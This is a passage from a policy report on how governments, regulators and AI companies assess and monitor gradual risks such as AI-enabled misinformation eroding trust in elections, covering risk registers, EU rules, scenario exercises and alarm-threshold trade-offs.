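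That is a reasonable way to avoid a number nobody can defend. But it means a minister can't compare disinformation with a pandemic, or with the other 25 chronic risks. The fall in trust also can't be used as an estimate of AI's effect, because almost all of the period from 2015 to 2023 came before ChatGPT was released.

The government does connect the two lists. In *Climate Change*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2025) said that officials consider how chronic trends could change the likelihood and impact of the risks in the register. For instance, misinformation might hamper the response to a flood by making people distrust the authorities. This method counts slow harms only when they make a sudden emergency worse. If people stopped believing election results and no emergency followed, the loss of trust would not appear in any likelihood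 score.

In July 2026 the government added interference in the democratic process to the register, which moved part of the misinformation scenario onto the acute list. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new risk includes attacks on election infrastructure, harassment of candidates or voters, leaks of hacked information, and "deterioration of the online information space". Readers would learn little about that deterioration from a single likelihood covering all four, because an email could be leaked next week, while a loss of trust could take 20 years.

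The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) describes the register as a planning tool, not a prediction. Democratic interference was added a week after ministers announced tougher checks on company donations and a cap on overseas donations. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on preparing for emergencies, still lists deepfakes that divide communities and lower trust as one of the country's longer-term challenges.

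The Netherlands has tried harder to rate such threats. For its 2022 national risk assessment, analysts turned threats such as polarisation and interference in democracy into specific scenarios and rated how likely each was on a five-step scale. Officials can then compare these scenarios with floods and epidemics. But analysts have to turn a gradual process into an event before they can rate it, and the rating applies only to that event.

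### Planning without a likelihood

The Chronic Risks Analysis offers organisations an exercise that resembles robust decision making without the computer model. A group of staff picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short stories about how the risks might combine. The group keeps the most challenging story and works out its consequences after 2 to 3, 3 to 5, and 5 to 20 years. It then looks for gaps in the organisation's current plans and chooses three actions to prioritise. The instructions tell participants not to limit themselves to what seems likely.

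A city election office could write a scenario that combines disinformation with a shortage of skilled staff. Experienced officials leave after years of threats, their replacements make small counting errors, and fabricated videos present the errors as fraud. The office might then decide to train reserve staff and let observers from every party watch recounts, which would both help even if the videos never appeared.

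The exercise works best for cheap precautions like these. It can't show whether the office should spend half its budget on them. Also, a group that discards the stories it finds least challenging may come to think that disaster is normal. To guard against this, the guidance is for participants to expect a mixture of good and bad, and to ask about the advantages of a bleak future or the disadvantages of a rosy one.

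Officials apply similar reasoning to acute risks. The guide to the 2026 register says that nobody can perfectly predict how risks will unfold, and describes preparing for consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services. Shared consequences are easy to identify for floods and cyberattacks, which can both cut off the power. A loss of trust in elections shares fewer consequences with other emergencies, although any government would find it harder to evacuate a town if residents didn't believe its warnings.

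### What EU law asks of companies

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives companies part of the job of assessing these risks. Every year, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks their services pose to society, including harm to civic discourse and elections. They must consider both the severity and the probability of each risk, and take reasonable steps to reduce it.

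The law doesn't prescribe a probability scale or set a maximum level of risk. In their published assessments, platforms have tended to use ratings such as "low" or "high" instead of percentages. A regulator can ask why a company chose "low", but can't later calculate a Brier score for that rating.

Developers of AI models have similar freedom. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, helps them show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most advanced models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. This covers AI that helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. Signatories must estimate how probable and how severe the harm is, but they can use words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers.

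AI companies have mostly based their safety policies on what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its policy, to identify models that could be misused to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities tracked under its main safety policy in April 2025. It said it would handle the risk through other measures, such as its rules for users.

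Companies can measure a model's abilities before they release it, for example by testing its persuasiveness in experiments. But persuasiveness is only an early part of the misinformation scenario. A highly persuasive model might do little harm if few people discussed politics with it, and a less persuasive one could still fill social media with hostile posts.

Assessing one company at a time can also miss harm that accumulates across companies. Suppose 20 companies each raise a country's yearly hazard of breakdown by 5%, starting from 0.26%. Each would correctly find that its own service raises the ten-year risk by only about 0.1 percentage points. If the increases multiply, together they raise it from 2.6% to 6.7%. Each share looks trivial beside the total, as in Kasirzadeh's comparison with greenhouse gases. A regulator would have to add up the contributions, and there is no obvious way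 to do that with ratings such as "low".

### Watching instead of forecasting

A government that can't forecast a slow decline might try to notice it early. Officials would choose indicators, set a trigger level for each, and decide in advance what to do if an indicator crosses its level. This makes it harder to explain away a bad result. The Leadership Now Project's *US Political Risk Assessment*, a tracker from an American business group, scores one area, which includes the erosion of institutions, at 7.5. A company could use such a score as an indicator if it had already decided what to do when the score reached 8.

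For the misinformation scenario, four indicators would cover most of the chain. The trigger levels here are illustrations:

| Indicator | Possible trigger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to AI content, from volunteers' social media feeds | The unlabelled AI-made share of political posts doubles in a year | Doesn't show whether anyone was affected |
| Trust in election officials, from a yearly survey | A fall of 5 points in three years | Distrustful people may not answer |
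| Partisan hostility, from ratings of the other party on a 0-to-100 scale | A fall of 4 points in three years, twice the usual American trend | Has many causes besides AI |
| Acceptance of results, from a survey after each election | Fewer than half of the losing side's voters think the count was fair | May come too late |

Exposure is probably the earliest of the four signs, but it is hard to measure by asking people. The House of Lords Library, which does research for the upper house of the UK Parliament, cites a survey in which 56% of social media users, and 65% of those aged 16 to 34, said they had come across misleading or false news. People can report only the falsehoods they recognised, so the figure might rise because there are more falsehoods or because people are better at spotting them.

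Acceptance of election results is much closer to the feared outcome. It is also harder to dismiss than a general survey about trust, particularly if losing candidates refuse to concede. But elections may be four or five years apart, and by the time millions of people reject a result, the decline may be hard to reverse.

### False alarms and late alarms

Survey results move up and down by chance, so a sensitive trigger produces false alarms and an insensitive one notices real declines late. Suppose measured trust in election officials usually stays level but varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 points. A real decline would lower it by an average of 3 points a year. If each year's change is independent and follows a bell curve, the choices are:

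| Yearly fall that sets off the alarm | False alarm in a normal year | Alarm in a year of real decline | Average wait for the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 16% | 69% | 1.4 years |
| 3 points | 7% | 50% | 2 years |
| 4 points | 2% | 31% | 3.2 years |
| 5 points | 0.6% | 16% | 6.3 years |

Adding indicators makes a false alarm more likely. If ten independent indicators each had a 7% chance of a false alarm in a normal year, about half of normal years would have at least one.

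Measuring the fall in trust over a longer period reduces false alarms. An alarm that goes off when trust falls by at least 5 points over three years would catch about 88% of real declines and give a false alarm in about 7% of normal three-year periods. A 3-point yearly alarm would catch the same share within three years, but with a 19% chance of a false alarm. However, the longer test always takes three years, whereas the yearly alarm might go off after one.

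Officials still need a base rate for real declines to interpret an alarm. If there is a 5% chance that a real decline is under way in a given year, about 28% of the 3-point alarms will be genuine, compared with 57% of the 5-point alarms. Monitoring gives officials new evidence for updating the base rate.

The right trigger level depends on the response it sets off. A fall of 3 points might justify a larger survey or more public recounts, because those cost little and do no harm if the alarm is false. A restriction on political content should require much stronger evidence. Officials can use the break-even rule to set a separate trigger for each response.

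Waiting for strong evidence can also do harm. In the model of falling trust, with the strongest feedback and a public that sees removals as censorship, adopting both policies from the start limits the 20-year loss to 29 points. If the government begins with ballots and reporters and adds removals only after ten years, the loss is 41 points. That is worse than the 33 points from never adding removals, because by then the backlash acts on much more distrust. A late response can therefore do more harm than none, and officials should ask whether an emergency measure would still work once people had stopped trusting them.

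### Who keeps watch

Some governments already monitor parts of the scenario, mainly around elections. Before Latvia's parliamentary election in October 2026, a group of public bodies used monitoring tools to look for fake accounts, coordinated activity and artificially amplified posts. Jauns.lv's *Gatavošanās vēlēšanām norit raiti, bet izplatās apdraudoši vēstījumi, ziņo Valsts kanceleja* reports that the group also recorded common messages that undermine trust, such as claims that everything was already decided and voting was pointless. This kind of monitoring can identify a campaign within days, but it doesn't measure whether voters believed the messages or came to dislike each other more.

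Australia has a permanent taskforce of agencies responsible for intelligence, policing, cybersecurity and financial regulation, among others. RUSI's *Australia’s Democratic Coordination in an Age of Foreign Interference*, a commentary from a British defence and security institute, argues that no single agency can see the whole problem. It may take financial investigators to trace a donation, for example, and intelligence officers to find the source of a disinformation campaign. The taskforce's board advises the Electoral Commissioner on threats to the real and perceived integrity of elections. Perceived integrity matters for the misinformation scenario because a fair election can't settle a dispute if the losers think it was rigged.

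Monitoring works only while someone is willing to report bad news. In March 2026, with midterm elections due that year, the US intelligence agencies' annual assessment of worldwide threats left out foreign threats to American elections for the first time in nearly a decade, according to Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026). Someone relying on these assessments might have concluded that the danger had disappeared. A government that benefits from distrust has little reason to publish evidence of it, so at least some of the indicators should come from universities, courts or electoral bodies whose budgets ministers can't easily cut.
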